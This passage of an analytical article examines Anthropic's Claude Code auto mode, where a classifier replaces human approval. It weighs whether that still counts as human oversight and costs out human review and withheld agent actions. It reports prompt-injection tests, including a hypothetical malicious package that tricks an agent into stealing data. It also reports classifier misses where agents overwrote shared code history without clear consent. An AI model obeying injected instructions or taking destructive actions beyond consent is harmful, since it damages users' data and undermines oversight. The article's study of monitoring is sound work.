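Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about satisfied customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions will involve more serious risks whichever method of review is better. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If each mode had 24 harmful sessions, but the safety system had flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions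 and only 380 manual ones, the rates would still be 2.4% and 6.3%.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test recent Claude models against attacks that hide instructions in content an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that tells the agent to run what looks like a normal setup step but steals the user's data.

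Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

### Whether automated review is still human oversight

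Supporters of automated review point out that the classifier stopped far more of the planted commands than the testers did and doesn't get tired. It also lets people do other things because, according to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

One criticism of auto mode is that it moves trust from one AI system to a very similar one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as judges can favour outputs like their own. The more serious risk is that both systems make the same mistake. Suppose a classifier catches none of the errors that come from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent, and 89% of the rest. If half of all errors come from shared misunderstandings, it catches only about 45% overall.

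Anthropic's analysis of the 17% gives some reason for concern, because in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change to a program doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the program's shared history. The agent had presumably misread the request in the same way. A user who reads the prompt has an advantage over any classifier because they know what they meant.

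Critics can also object that this is no longer human oversight. They are right about any single action that the classifier allows, because no person would notice an error and stop it. The usual reply is that people still set the rules and handle the exceptions. Users can tell auto mode which systems to trust, add actions that it must never allow, and decide what to do when it hands back control. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the health technology company Garner Health configured it not to approve messages to other people.

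The reply is only partly convincing. Human rules shape every decision, but people see only cases that the classifier blocks, so they never see the errors it lets through.

An organisation could instead send everything an automated reviewer blocks to a person. Suppose a classifier for payments blocked 89% of wrong actions and 0.4% of correct ones. If ten of the firm's 1,000 daily actions were wrong, it would block about 13 actions, including nine of the wrong ones. A person could check these carefully in less than an hour. If that person recognised 80% of the errors, the firm would stop about seven of the ten wrong actions with a person's informed agreement.

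That would be real oversight, and the reviewer would no longer face long runs of correct requests. But if the reviewer released any errors they failed to recognise, the firm would stop fewer than the nine errors the classifier blocked on its own. A firm might therefore require a second opinion before anyone releases a blocked payment. These rates come from tests on programming, and a payments classifier might not match them.

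### Actions to withhold from agents

A firm can bar agents from taking an action if neither a person nor software can reliably catch an error in it before the error does irreversible harm. The decision depends on what the alternatives cost.

Six of the 100 daily actions that involve new suppliers are wrong. We assume that each uncaught error costs £1,000, a person needs 15 minutes to do the job without an agent, and people get 1% of these actions wrong.

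| Arrangement | Staff time per action | Expected loss per action | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent, with a reviewer who catches 20% of errors | little | £48 | about £48 |
| Agent, with a careful four-minute check | £2 | £12 | £14 |
| Person does the job | £7.50 | £10 | £17.50 |

Careful review is the cheapest arrangement, but it takes 400 minutes a day, slightly more than one reviewer has. If the firm can't staff it, withholding these actions from agents is much better than nominal oversight. For the 900 actions with familiar suppliers, the expected loss with a poor reviewer is only about £3.60 per action, so the agents should keep that work.

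Withholding would still be expensive. Handling the 100 actions would take 25 hours of human work a day, more than four people could do at six hours each, and new suppliers might wait longer for their money. Some uses of agents would lose most of their value. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three proposed code changes waiting in the morning. That task is a good candidate for autonomy because the agent could measure its own progress and its changes remained proposals until someone accepted them.

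A firm can withhold only part of a task from an agent. The agent could collect the invoice and the order, and a person could then make the transfer using the supplier's confirmed details. This protects the firm only if the person consults the original records, because copying the account number from the agent's summary is no more of a check than approving a transfer the agent prepared.

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm if an attacker misled the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice depends on careful review, which Anthropic's own study gives little reason to assume. A firm could apply Green's presumption here by keeping such changes away from agents until its reviewers catch enough planted errors in tests.

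The firm could also make the action reversible. If the bank held every payment to a new supplier for 24 hours, the firm could cancel a mistaken payment it discovered overnight. The delay would give a reviewer more time to find the error, but no more knowledge or evidence to help recognise it.
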